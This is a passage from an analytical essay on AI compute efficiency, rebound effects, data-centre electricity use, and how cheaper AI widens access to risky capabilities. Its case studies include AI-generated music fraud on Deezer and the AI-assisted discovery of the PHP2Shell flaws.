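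**Training methods.** A lab that learns to train a model with half the compute can use the saving for more experiments instead of a larger final run, and some of those experiments will lead to the next improvement. For OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run used less than 25 percent of spending on research compute, according to Ostrovsky. The rest went to experiments and abandoned models.

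**Reasoning.** Efficiency gains can also lead to more computing per answer. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a standard request to an AI agent uses around 1.1 Wh of GPU electricity and one with reasoning around 50 Wh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, switching from standard to reasoning requests offsets about twenty months of efficiency gains.

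Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* (2026) that agents also increase the number of requests, because they make them without waiting for a person. *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026) reports that its writer used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks with a single coding agent, which mostly re-read its own working memory. That is 57 million tokens a day, or about 570 books' worth of text.

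The yearly rates show how far growth in scale has outrun growth in efficiency:

| Quantity | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Computing per watt at the largest sites | 1.4 times |
| Compute needed for a given training result | 0.35 times |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times |
| Total AI computing capacity in the world | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |

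The figure for total capacity is Epoch AI's average since 2022. Serving software has also improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

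### Whether demand for reasoning can saturate

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that these gains will never turn into energy savings. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Earlier waves of computing, such as search and video streaming, slowed when markets matured and people had no more attention to give them.
2. Language models had their own limit, the supply of text written by people. Once a model had learned from most of the good text, more training added little, and developers turned to smaller and cheaper models.
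3. Reasoning models can get around that limit. They learn by trying problems and receiving a reward for good answers, and other models can do the grading.
4. They can also use more compute on each question, by searching through more possible solutions and checking their own work.
5. Better performance therefore always has a use for more compute, and developers reinvest every efficiency gain. Wiesner and colleagues expect this to hold even if hardware became 10 times and software 1,000 times more efficient.

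The fourth step is well supported, at least for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The fifth step is the weak one, because someone has to find the better answer worth its cost.

Suppose a correct result is worth $10 and each doubling of compute raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points, so each doubling is worth 30 cents. A buyer who starts with 1 cent of compute will double it five times, to 32 cents, and stop, because the next doubling would cost 32 cents. If compute becomes half as expensive, the buyer doubles once more and again spends 32 cents. Compute per task doubles, and if energy per calculation has also halved, electricity use stays the same. So a task with no saturation point produces a rebound of 100 percent. For electricity use to rise, buyers have to run more tasks or more valuable ones.

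Many tasks reach a point where more computing barely improves the results. If a model already sorts invoices correctly 99 times in 100, longer reasoning can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point, and an efficiency gain on that work mostly saves electricity. Total electricity use then depends on how quickly people find harder work for the models, which Wiesner and colleagues don't estimate. Their evidence of growth comes largely from construction and company plans, which reflect what companies expect to sell. For example, xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, and OpenAI aims to add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

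Capital is probably the nearest limit. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects a further 75 percent rise in 2026. It says data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, which makes the pace of investment sensitive to market sentiment. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending grows about 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Two more years at that rate would take its annual spending from about $40 billion to about $640 billion, almost as much as those five companies will invest in 2026.

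Chip supply has already slowed the growth of AI computing. The combined computing power of new AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. OpenAI has increased its computing power 4-fold a year while the world's stock tripled, but only by taking a larger share. Epoch AI concludes that the whole buildout would have to accelerate for the labs to keep scaling, and investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

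Power shortages delay projects more than they prevent them. Gas-turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable. Ostrovsky still expects US supply to keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. A single training run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest American power plant can produce, but developers could spread the run across several sites.

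These limits on capital, chips and power can slow the growth of computing, and could stop it for a time, but they don't satisfy the demand for it. If every chip is busy, a better algorithm produces more answers with the same electricity instead of saving any. Wiesner and colleagues are therefore right that efficiency alone is unlikely to shrink AI's energy use soon, but they haven't shown that demand is unbounded.

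### Why data-centre electricity barely rose from 2010 to 2018

Between 2010 and 2018, computation in data centres rose 550 percent while their electricity use rose about 6 percent, to roughly 205 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to figures cited by Wiesner and colleagues. Energy per computation therefore fell by 84 percent, or about 20 percent a year.

Some of the efficiency gains came from better processors and disks. Much of the rest came from companies moving their work out of small server rooms, where many machines sat nearly idle, and into large cloud data centres. Cloud operators ran many customers' programs on each server and used far less energy on cooling.

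Companies can't repeat most of those savings. The largest operators already have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.1, so removing all their overhead would save only 9 percent of their electricity. Older buildings have more to gain. Bringing the world's capacity-weighted average down from 1.36 to 1.1 would save 19 percent, which is a little more than one year of data-centre growth at the 2025 rate. AI chips also have less idle time to fill. In Epoch AI's model of a typical US data centre, the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, so even running it at full capacity would add only about 40 percent more work.

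AI hardware still does about 40 percent more calculation per joule each year, although Wiesner and colleagues warn that physical limits make further gains harder and more expensive. The current rate reduces energy per calculation by 29 percent a year, compared with 20 percent a year in the flat decade. Growth in computing has changed more, from an average of 26 percent a year between 2010 and 2018 to about 230 percent a year for AI computing capacity now. These two growth rates cover different things, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

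### Google's prompts and Google's electricity

Google reported that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The later figure was 0.24 Wh, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. Google cautions that the estimates have not been independently verified and that energy per prompt will change as models and users' habits change.

Google's electricity use rose, however, reaching 43.6 TWh in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports an increase of 37 percent, after 27 percent the year before, to about 3.5 times the 2019 level. The total is better supported than the prompt figure, because Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers the energy use of Google's parent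 company, Alphabet, which was 44.0 TWh including fuel, and the accountants found nothing that needed material correction.

Both numbers can be right because text prompts use very little of Google's electricity. A billion median prompts a day would take 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2 percent of the total. If Gemini had answered a billion prompts a day in both years, the 33-fold improvement would have saved about 2.8 TWh. Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. The data centres also train models, run search and video, and serve cloud customers, and Google doesn't publish a breakdown showing which of these grew most.

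Google can save little more electricity by cutting data-centre overhead. The company says its data centres use 83 percent less overhead energy than the industry average, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). Compared with the Uptime Institute's average PUE of 1.52, that implies a PUE of about 1.09. Removing all the remaining overhead would offset roughly three months of growth at the 2025 rate.

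Emissions rose 18 percent, mainly because of chip and server manufacturing. Electricity use grew faster, and clean-energy contracts explain much of the difference. Ernst & Young lists Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy as 15.1 million tonnes based on local grids and 2.8 million after counting the contracts.

### World and national electricity use

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and its central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3 percent of the world's demand. Data centres' electricity use grew 17 percent in 2025, against 3 percent for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI grew 50 percent. Gartner's estimate for 2025 is lower, at 447 TWh, so even the current total is uncertain.

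The 50 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data. A stock of AI chips that tripled in 2025 and became 1.4 times as efficient should draw about twice as much power. The two organisations may define AI data centres differently, and some chips sold in 2025 probably still lacked buildings or grid connections at the end of the year.

Projections to 2030 diverge far more. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use in five years, growing about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. Ostrovsky notes that if current trends continue, AI data centres in the United States will demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The IEA projects that all the world's data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Its analysts assume that shortages will slow growth, whereas current trends can continue only if companies overcome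 those shortages.

Data centres' share of electricity use depends heavily on location. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) puts it at about 4.4 percent in the US in 2023 and cites a projection that it will triple by 2028. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects a lower share for 2028, between 6.7 and 12 percent. AI accounts for a few percent of US electricity use, compared with 12 percent for air conditioning. In Ireland, data centres use about 20 percent of the national supply, as Rottenberg and colleagues report, and almost half of US data centre capacity is in five regions.

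Data centres still account for a small part of the growth in global electricity demand. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) names industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main causes of growth in 2025. Data centres added about 70 TWh, roughly 8 percent of the increase.

AI could also change energy use elsewhere. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, while proven uses of AI could save energy equal to 3 percent of final consumption by then. The saving depends on companies overcoming barriers such as a lack of skills and data.

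### The forecast of a plateau

In 2022 David Patterson and co-authors, most of them at Google, published *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They argued that efficient models, specialised chips, efficient cloud data centres and cleaner locations could together cut the energy and emissions of a training run many times over. Machine learning had stayed below 15 percent of Google's energy use for three years. They predicted that total emissions from training would fall by 2030 if the whole field adopted these practices.

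"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" was right about the cost of a fixed result, which has fallen quickly, but the plateau hasn't come. The power needed to train a frontier model has doubled each year, and the final run for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky. Machine learning's steady share of Google's energy use was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because 15 percent of a total that doubles is twice as much energy. The forecast could still come true by 2030, since it concerned carbon, which cleaner electricity can reduce. But for it to come true through efficiency, labs would have to stop reinvesting their savings.

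Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, however, warned in the journal *Joule* in 2021 that alarming projections of computing's energy use had long proved unreliable. Around 2000, for example, some commentators expected the internet to use half of US electricity within a decade. Such forecasts typically assumed that a short period of rapid growth would continue, or combined new traffic figures with old efficiency figures.

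Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeats an estimate that data centres could use almost 1,050 TWh by 2026, while Gartner forecasts 565 TWh for that year. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different things, but reaching the higher figure would require data centres to more than double their 2025 electricity use in a single year. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) is more sceptical and predicts that the investment boom will collapse and electricity use for language models will remain modest.

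Koomey and Masanet criticise bad methods, but their criticism doesn't imply that electricity use will stay flat. Use has grown about 12 percent a year since 2017, and the 17 percent growth in 2025 is an estimate of what happened, not an extrapolation. Data centres are using much more electricity each year, though the most extreme projections have been too high.

### How much of the growth efficiency caused

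As with coal and lighting, a joint rise in efficiency and energy use doesn't show that one caused the other. At the largest data centres, where computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, the effect of better chips depends on what the owners would have done without them:

- If they needed a fixed amount of computing, the old chips would have required 3.3 times the power. Efficiency cut electricity use by 30 percent.
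- If they had a fixed budget, and the old chips cost and drew as much as the new ones, they would have bought the same number. Efficiency had no effect on electricity use, and the owners got more computing.
- If the sites were worth expanding only because chips had improved, power wouldn't have grown at all. Efficiency caused the whole increase.

Assuming a fixed budget is probably closest to the truth for chips, because investors' money and factory output have set the pace of construction. Growth in training compute also supports this. Training compute grew 5-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and one quarter from cheaper chips.

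Part of that spending is a response to efficiency gains. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, and a free service of that size would be hard to sustain at 2023's cost per answer. Investors may also pay for larger models because better training methods have made the results more useful. There is no reliable estimate of either effect. New abilities would have attracted customers and investment even if prices had not changed, as agents seem to have done.

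A fall in investment would help separate the effects of investment and efficiency gains on data-centre electricity use. If electricity use levelled off while chips and software kept improving, investment would appear to be the main cause of the boom. If it kept rising as existing sites filled up with cheaper and more numerous requests, efficiency gains would appear to have played a larger part.

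## How cheaper AI increases risky uses

When better chips and methods cut the cost of repeating last year's AI result to a quarter, the leading labs tend to spend the saving on a stronger model. Some people who could not afford to repeat the old result before now can. This matters if the result is a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws in widely used software. Existing harmful uses, such as fraud, also become cheaper to run in bulk.

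### The access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people and organisations can afford to train a model that reaches it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year, so the largest spenders keep reaching new levels of performance.

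Two examples show how quickly AI training costs have fallen. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

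Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The largest lab reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest lab has a much stronger model, unless performance has hit a ceiling. Defenders can prepare during what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, the time between the discovery of the ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

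A simple formula gives its length if performance depends only on spending and everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods:

years of warning = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If the leader first reaches the ability with a $100 million training run, the warning times are:

| Follower's budget | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 4-fold a year |
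|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

Faster efficiency gains give defenders less warning, while higher spending by the leader gives them more, because the leader discovers the ability sooner and the follower's date stays the same. If the leader spent $1 billion on a run and the cost of matching it fell 4-fold each year, defenders would have 5.0 years before someone with $1 million caught up, instead of 3.3. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead.

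These times are upper limits because the formula assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves, an assumption Pilz and colleagues drop later in their paper. A developer can sell access to a model while still monitoring customers and blocking some of them. It can also publish the model's parameters, which spreads the ability immediately and irreversibly. A thief can also steal the parameters. Someone with a published model pays only to run it, and the price of running a model of fixed capability has fallen faster than training costs. The warning time then lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model.

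Defenders also lose time if the developer doesn't notice a dangerous ability. Some of these abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, and by then the critical period could already be over.

### The arithmetic of volume

Total harm follows the same kind of identity as total electricity use:

expected harm = number of uses × average harm per use

If a safety improvement halves the harm per use while use triples, total harm rises by half, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If use grows m-fold, harm per use has to fall by a fraction 1 − 1/m to keep total harm constant. A tenfold price cut raises use 6.3-fold at an elasticity of 0.8, so safeguards would need to remove 84 percent of the harm per use to keep the total from rising. At an elasticity of 1.1, they would need to remove 92 percent.

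Developers often describe safety as a rate, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or the share of its answers that are harmful. Like watt-hours per prompt, these rates don't account for the number of queries. If a chatbot answers 10 million queries a day and one answer in 10,000 is harmful, it gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the rate improves to one in 20,000 while traffic grows to 30 million queries a day, it gives 1,500.

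A provider can also improve the rate without preventing any harm. If the same chatbot takes on another 20 million harmless queries a day, such as sorting invoices, its rate falls to one in 30,000, but it still gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. Similarly, plugging in idle servers improves a data centre's PUE.

Cheaper queries also weaken a safeguard that works most of the time. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 99 times in 100, and each attempt costs 10 cents. Someone with $1 gets ten attempts and has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. After a tenfold price cut, the same dollar buys 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance, although the refusal rate hasn't changed. This assumes the attempts are independent and the provider doesn't block the account, so a provider that watches for repeated attempts can recover much of the lost protection.

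The identity also has limits, because its average can hide a few very severe cases and harm doesn't always grow in proportion to use. For example, a thousand copies of a fake song do less than a thousand times the damage of one if nobody listens to the extra copies.

Cheaper tokens also do little to encourage fraud when its main cost is a person's time. An agent that could replace most of that time would lower the cost far more, so better models probably matter more than cheaper ones here.

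### Fixed compute thresholds

Under some laws, whether a model needs extra scrutiny depends on how much compute was used to train it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that level, in 2023, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite.

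Efficiency gains reduce what such a threshold catches. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is an assumption here but close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.8-fold, it falls like this:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After two years, a developer could use one-ninth of the compute threshold to train a model as capable as the one that first prompted concern. The threshold also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses to answer, which can add to its abilities after training.

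At the same time, the threshold catches more and more models because training budgets are growing. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force. The threshold therefore appears to remain at 10^25 operations.

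Updating the threshold is hard because regulators might want it to serve either of two purposes. They would have to divide it by three each year to keep covering the same capability, but multiply it by about five each year, the rate at which frontier training compute has grown, to keep covering only the largest training runs. After two years, the two versions would be 1.1 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations, a 225-fold difference.

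The access and performance effects suggest that new dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs and spread later to cheaper models. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find those runs, but it can't stop the spread. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of the largest compute users to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Rules that target capability or the pace of development raise separate problems.

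### AI-generated music on Deezer

For almost two years, the French music streaming service Deezer has used its own detection software to count uploads of AI-generated music, one doubtful use of cheap AI. The figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* and, for October 2026, Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

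| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

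Uploads of AI music grew about ninefold in 21 months. Uploads of other music hardly changed between November 2025 and April 2026, so AI tracks added to the total instead of replacing other tracks.

AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, however. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the 85 percent still held in 2026, fraudulent plays of AI tracks would make up roughly 1 to 2.5 percent of all streams, and genuine plays of them less than half a percent. Streaming services pay artists from a shared pool, so undetected fake plays take money from other musicians.

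Deezer limits the damage by leaving fraudulent streams out of its royalty payments and AI tracks out of its recommendations. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it excluded over 42 million tracks from recommendations. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of harm, and the cost of the remaining fraud is unknown. A study by the authors' rights body CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which Wendel cites, estimated that up to €4 billion of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. That forecast covers the whole industry and was made with the industry's participation. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

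The figures also do not show that lower cost caused the growth. Music generators improved over the same period, and Deezer does not publish what uploaders paid to make a track. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone would make so many songs with so few genuine listeners if each one cost much to produce.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a server. The security company Calif had found the first in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the flaws some weeks later using models from Google and OpenAI.

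The second discovery is good evidence for the access effect. If two friendly teams can find the same flaws within weeks of each other, a hostile one probably could too. Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools. But it also thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, so the work still required skilled people.

Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the public announcement, so defenders had a lead of seven to eleven weeks, depending on when in August Calif made its discovery. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). At that point, officials in Germany, the Netherlands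 and Japan had seen no successful attempts.

Some attacks did succeed within days. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack, apparently assisted by AI, that broke into 25 servers, three of them in a network linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports a breach at a European government body that also showed signs of AI use.

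These confirmed cases are few compared with the millions of attempts, and Irei (2026) asked in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the security industry had overreacted. The count is bound to be incomplete, though. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, 2026) that confirmed breaches usually surface weeks or months later. Some of the disruption also happened without any break-in, as when Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

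It is unclear how much AI changed the outcome. A small group of PHP's maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). A hostile team might have found it without AI, and an earlier fix would have prevented the emergency.

### Measured and inferred links

The evidence gets weaker along the chain from lower cost to more harm:

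| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A given level of AI performance gets cheaper | Measured | Benchmark costs and published prices |
| Lower prices raise total use | Measured over days and weeks, inferred over years | Price changes on OpenRouter |
| More people gain a dangerous ability | Partly measured | Two teams found the PHP flaws with AI; nobody has counted the attackers who could |
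| Harmful uses become more common | Measured in a few places | Deezer's uploads, though not all are harmful |
| Lower cost caused the increase | Inferred | Models became better as well as cheaper |
| Total harm rises | Inferred | Confirmed breaches and one fraud rate, with no trend for either |

Direct measurements of what AI-assisted fraud or flaw-finding costs would help most with the causal question, but they are hard to come by. Accounts of the PHP discoveries name the models and give no cost per flaw. A useful figure would include the time people spend checking reports, many of which may be false alarms:

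cost per confirmed flaw = (computing + checking) ÷ number of confirmed flaws

Suppose an audit uses $20,000 of computing and produces 200 reports, each of which takes an hour to check at $100 an hour. If four reports describe real flaws, finding each flaw costs $10,000. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would cut that to $5,500, because the checking still costs $20,000. A model that raised fewer false alarms could save more than one with cheaper tokens. With several years of figures like these, and similar ones for fraud, researchers could test whether harmful use grows as its cost falls.

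### When cheaper AI helps defenders

Defenders can buy the same cheap models as attackers. OpenAI argues that AI lets defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years, if they act within what it calls the defenders' window. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber-defence programme for defenders with few resources. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepts in *The Defender's Window* that AI also makes old security gaps easier for attackers to find, and treats this as a reason to hurry.

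The argument is strongest for software because fixing a flaw once at its source can protect everyone who installs the fix. But defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. In this invented example, a program has 100 flaws and defenders search first. Cheaper AI raises the share of flaws defenders find from 20 to 80 percent, and the share of the remaining flaws attackers find from 10 to 50 percent.

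| | Defenders find | Defenders fix | Flaws left | Attackers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheaper AI | 20 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| After, everything fixed | 80 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| After, half fixed | 80 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| After, defenders find 95 and fix them all | 95 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 |

When attackers and defenders have the same tools, attackers can end up with less than a third as many openings as before or almost four times as many, depending mostly on how thoroughly defenders search and how much they repair. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which funded Calif's audit of PHP, is meant to help with repairs. Its security engineers check reports before they reach a program's maintainers and help write the fixes, so that overworked volunteers don't just get a longer list of AI-found bugs.

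Organisations must still install the fix, and cheaper AI does less to speed up that step. VirusTotal, another Google-owned security company, counted more than five million internet addresses running PHP, and O'Reilly stressed that many of them are unmaintained or run versions too old to get the fix. Meanwhile, The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that attackers were using AI to exploit weaknesses sooner after finding them. After the PHP announcement, one security start-up built a working exploit in less than a day. For an organisation that takes a month to install updates, a cheaper way to find flaws probably does more harm than good.

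Cheaper AI helps attackers less when a central defender can check everything. Deezer can scan each uploaded track automatically and withhold payment, so cheaper generation gains a fraudster little unless the tracks also escape detection. With scam phone calls, each person who answers has to judge the call alone, so cheaper AI probably favours the attacker, though a phone company or bank that can screen calls or payments may offset some of that advantage.

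Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers can use their stronger models to protect others from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws first. This works less well as weaker models catch up, although a large developer may still be able to run many more copies. In biology even a large lead may not be enough, because a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. For such threats they suggest controlling physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which don't become easier to get when computing becomes cheaper.

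## How to judge whether a workload is worth running

Net social value would show which AI workloads deserve to grow. It is easy to define but hard to measure, and much of the available evidence measures activity instead.

### Net value per task

For a single task, the calculation is

net value = (chance that the output is correct and someone uses it × benefit over the best alternative) − compute cost − review cost − external cost

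Suppose a company has a model write short notes about possible customers. One note in five is both correct and used, and such a note is worth $2 more to salespeople than what a quick web search would have found. Each note costs $0.10 of compute and $0.50 of a colleague's time to check. It also does $0.02 of harm to outsiders, through pollution and unwanted sales calls. The average net value of a note is 0.2 × $2 − $0.10 − $0.50 − $0.02, or −$0.22.

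The price of compute then falls tenfold, and the company orders three times as many notes. The manager who orders the notes pays for the compute, while another team checks them.

| | Compute at $0.10 | Compute at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Net value per note | −$0.22 | −$0.13 |
| Gain per note to the manager | $0.30 | $0.39 |
| Number of notes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total net value | −$220 | −$390 |
| Total gain to the manager | $300 | $1,170 |

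The loss per note shrinks, but the total loss grows by 77 percent. This doesn't require a rebound above 100 percent. The manager's elasticity is only about 0.5, so if the compute per note also fell tenfold, total compute would fall by 70 percent. Energy per note, cost per note and total electricity use would all fall while the company lost more money.

Cheaper compute can do little for a task like this one, because checking makes up most of the cost. At the old price, the notes would break even if 31 percent of them were correct and useful, and with free compute the break-even rate would still be 26 percent. Raising the success rate from 20 to 30 percent would turn the loss of $0.13 into a gain of $0.07.

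The average value can also be positive when some tasks lose money. If the first 1,000 notes had a 50 percent chance of success, each would be worth $0.47 at the new price, or $470 in total. Another 2,000 notes with a 20 percent chance would lose $260 in total. The average note would still be worth $0.07, but the company would be better off without the last 2,000. When a price cut increases use, it therefore makes sense to evaluate the additional tasks separately.

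The best alternative is often a smaller model. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain complains that many companies use one of Anthropic's more capable models for everything, including emails. If a model that costs a tenth as much would write an equally good email, the expensive model adds no benefit, however useful the email is.

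The formula leaves out the harm from a wrong answer that someone acts on. For a sales note that harm is probably small, but for medical advice or bank transfers it could outweigh every other term.

### Why economists often welcome rebound

Energy analysts usually treat rebound as a loss, but many economists, including Gillingham and colleagues, see most of it as a benefit. When driving or computing becomes cheaper, people do more of it because the extra use is worth more to them than it costs.

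Suppose the buyer in the previous example bears every cost, including the checking, and still triples the number of tasks when the price of compute falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per task. The buyer saves $0.09 on each of the original 1,000 tasks, or $90. After the other costs, each of the 2,000 new tasks is worth between $0.01 and $0.10, so the average gain is about half of $0.09, which adds another $90. If each new task does $0.02 of harm to outsiders, the harm comes to $40, and society is still $140 better off.

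The argument holds only if the price covers the cost of supplying one more unit and the person who decides pays that price along with other costs, such as checking. External costs must also be small, and people need a fair idea of what they are buying. Borenstein examines how rebound changes when prices differ from the cost of one more unit and when consumers choose imperfectly. Both situations are common in AI.

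### Who pays for AI use

Most people who use consumer chatbots pay nothing or a flat monthly fee. Another question takes some of their time but no extra money, so they may ask it even when the answer is worth less than the cost of computing it.

The resulting waste can't exceed the cost of supplying the answer. A data centre uses about 0.8 kilowatt-hours per dollar of annual cost, so a short chat answer that uses 0.34 Wh (Bahi's figure) costs about 0.04 cents, and a coding agent's task that uses 150 Wh costs about 19 cents. These figures leave out training, staff and profit. The annoyance of paying for each chat answer would probably outweigh the savings. For agent tasks, the possible waste is several hundred times larger, which helps to explain why subscriptions usually have usage limits.

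**Features that are on by default.** Some AI output is produced without a request. An email program may summarise every message, for example. At 0.04 cents each, a billion summaries a day would cost about $425,000 a day. If people read one in 20, each summary read costs a little under a cent, which could still be worthwhile. But growth in token use doesn't show that people value the feature, because an unread summary adds as many tokens as a requested one. The missing figure is the share of unrequested outputs that people read.

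**Employers' budgets.** Employees choose how much AI to use, and their employer pays. For a time, some companies also rewarded use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes leaderboards that ranked staff by the tokens they used, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". ABC News reported that Meta ran an internal competition of this kind. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, suggested that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. Employees on a leaderboard paid nothing for tokens and gained status by using them, so the price they faced was in effect below zero.

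The bills then led companies to cut back. Constantin reports that by June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. The heaviest-spending companies were paying $7,500 per employee per month. Wang told ABC News that token costs at the large companies Bain advises had been doubling almost every other month. Even $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month.

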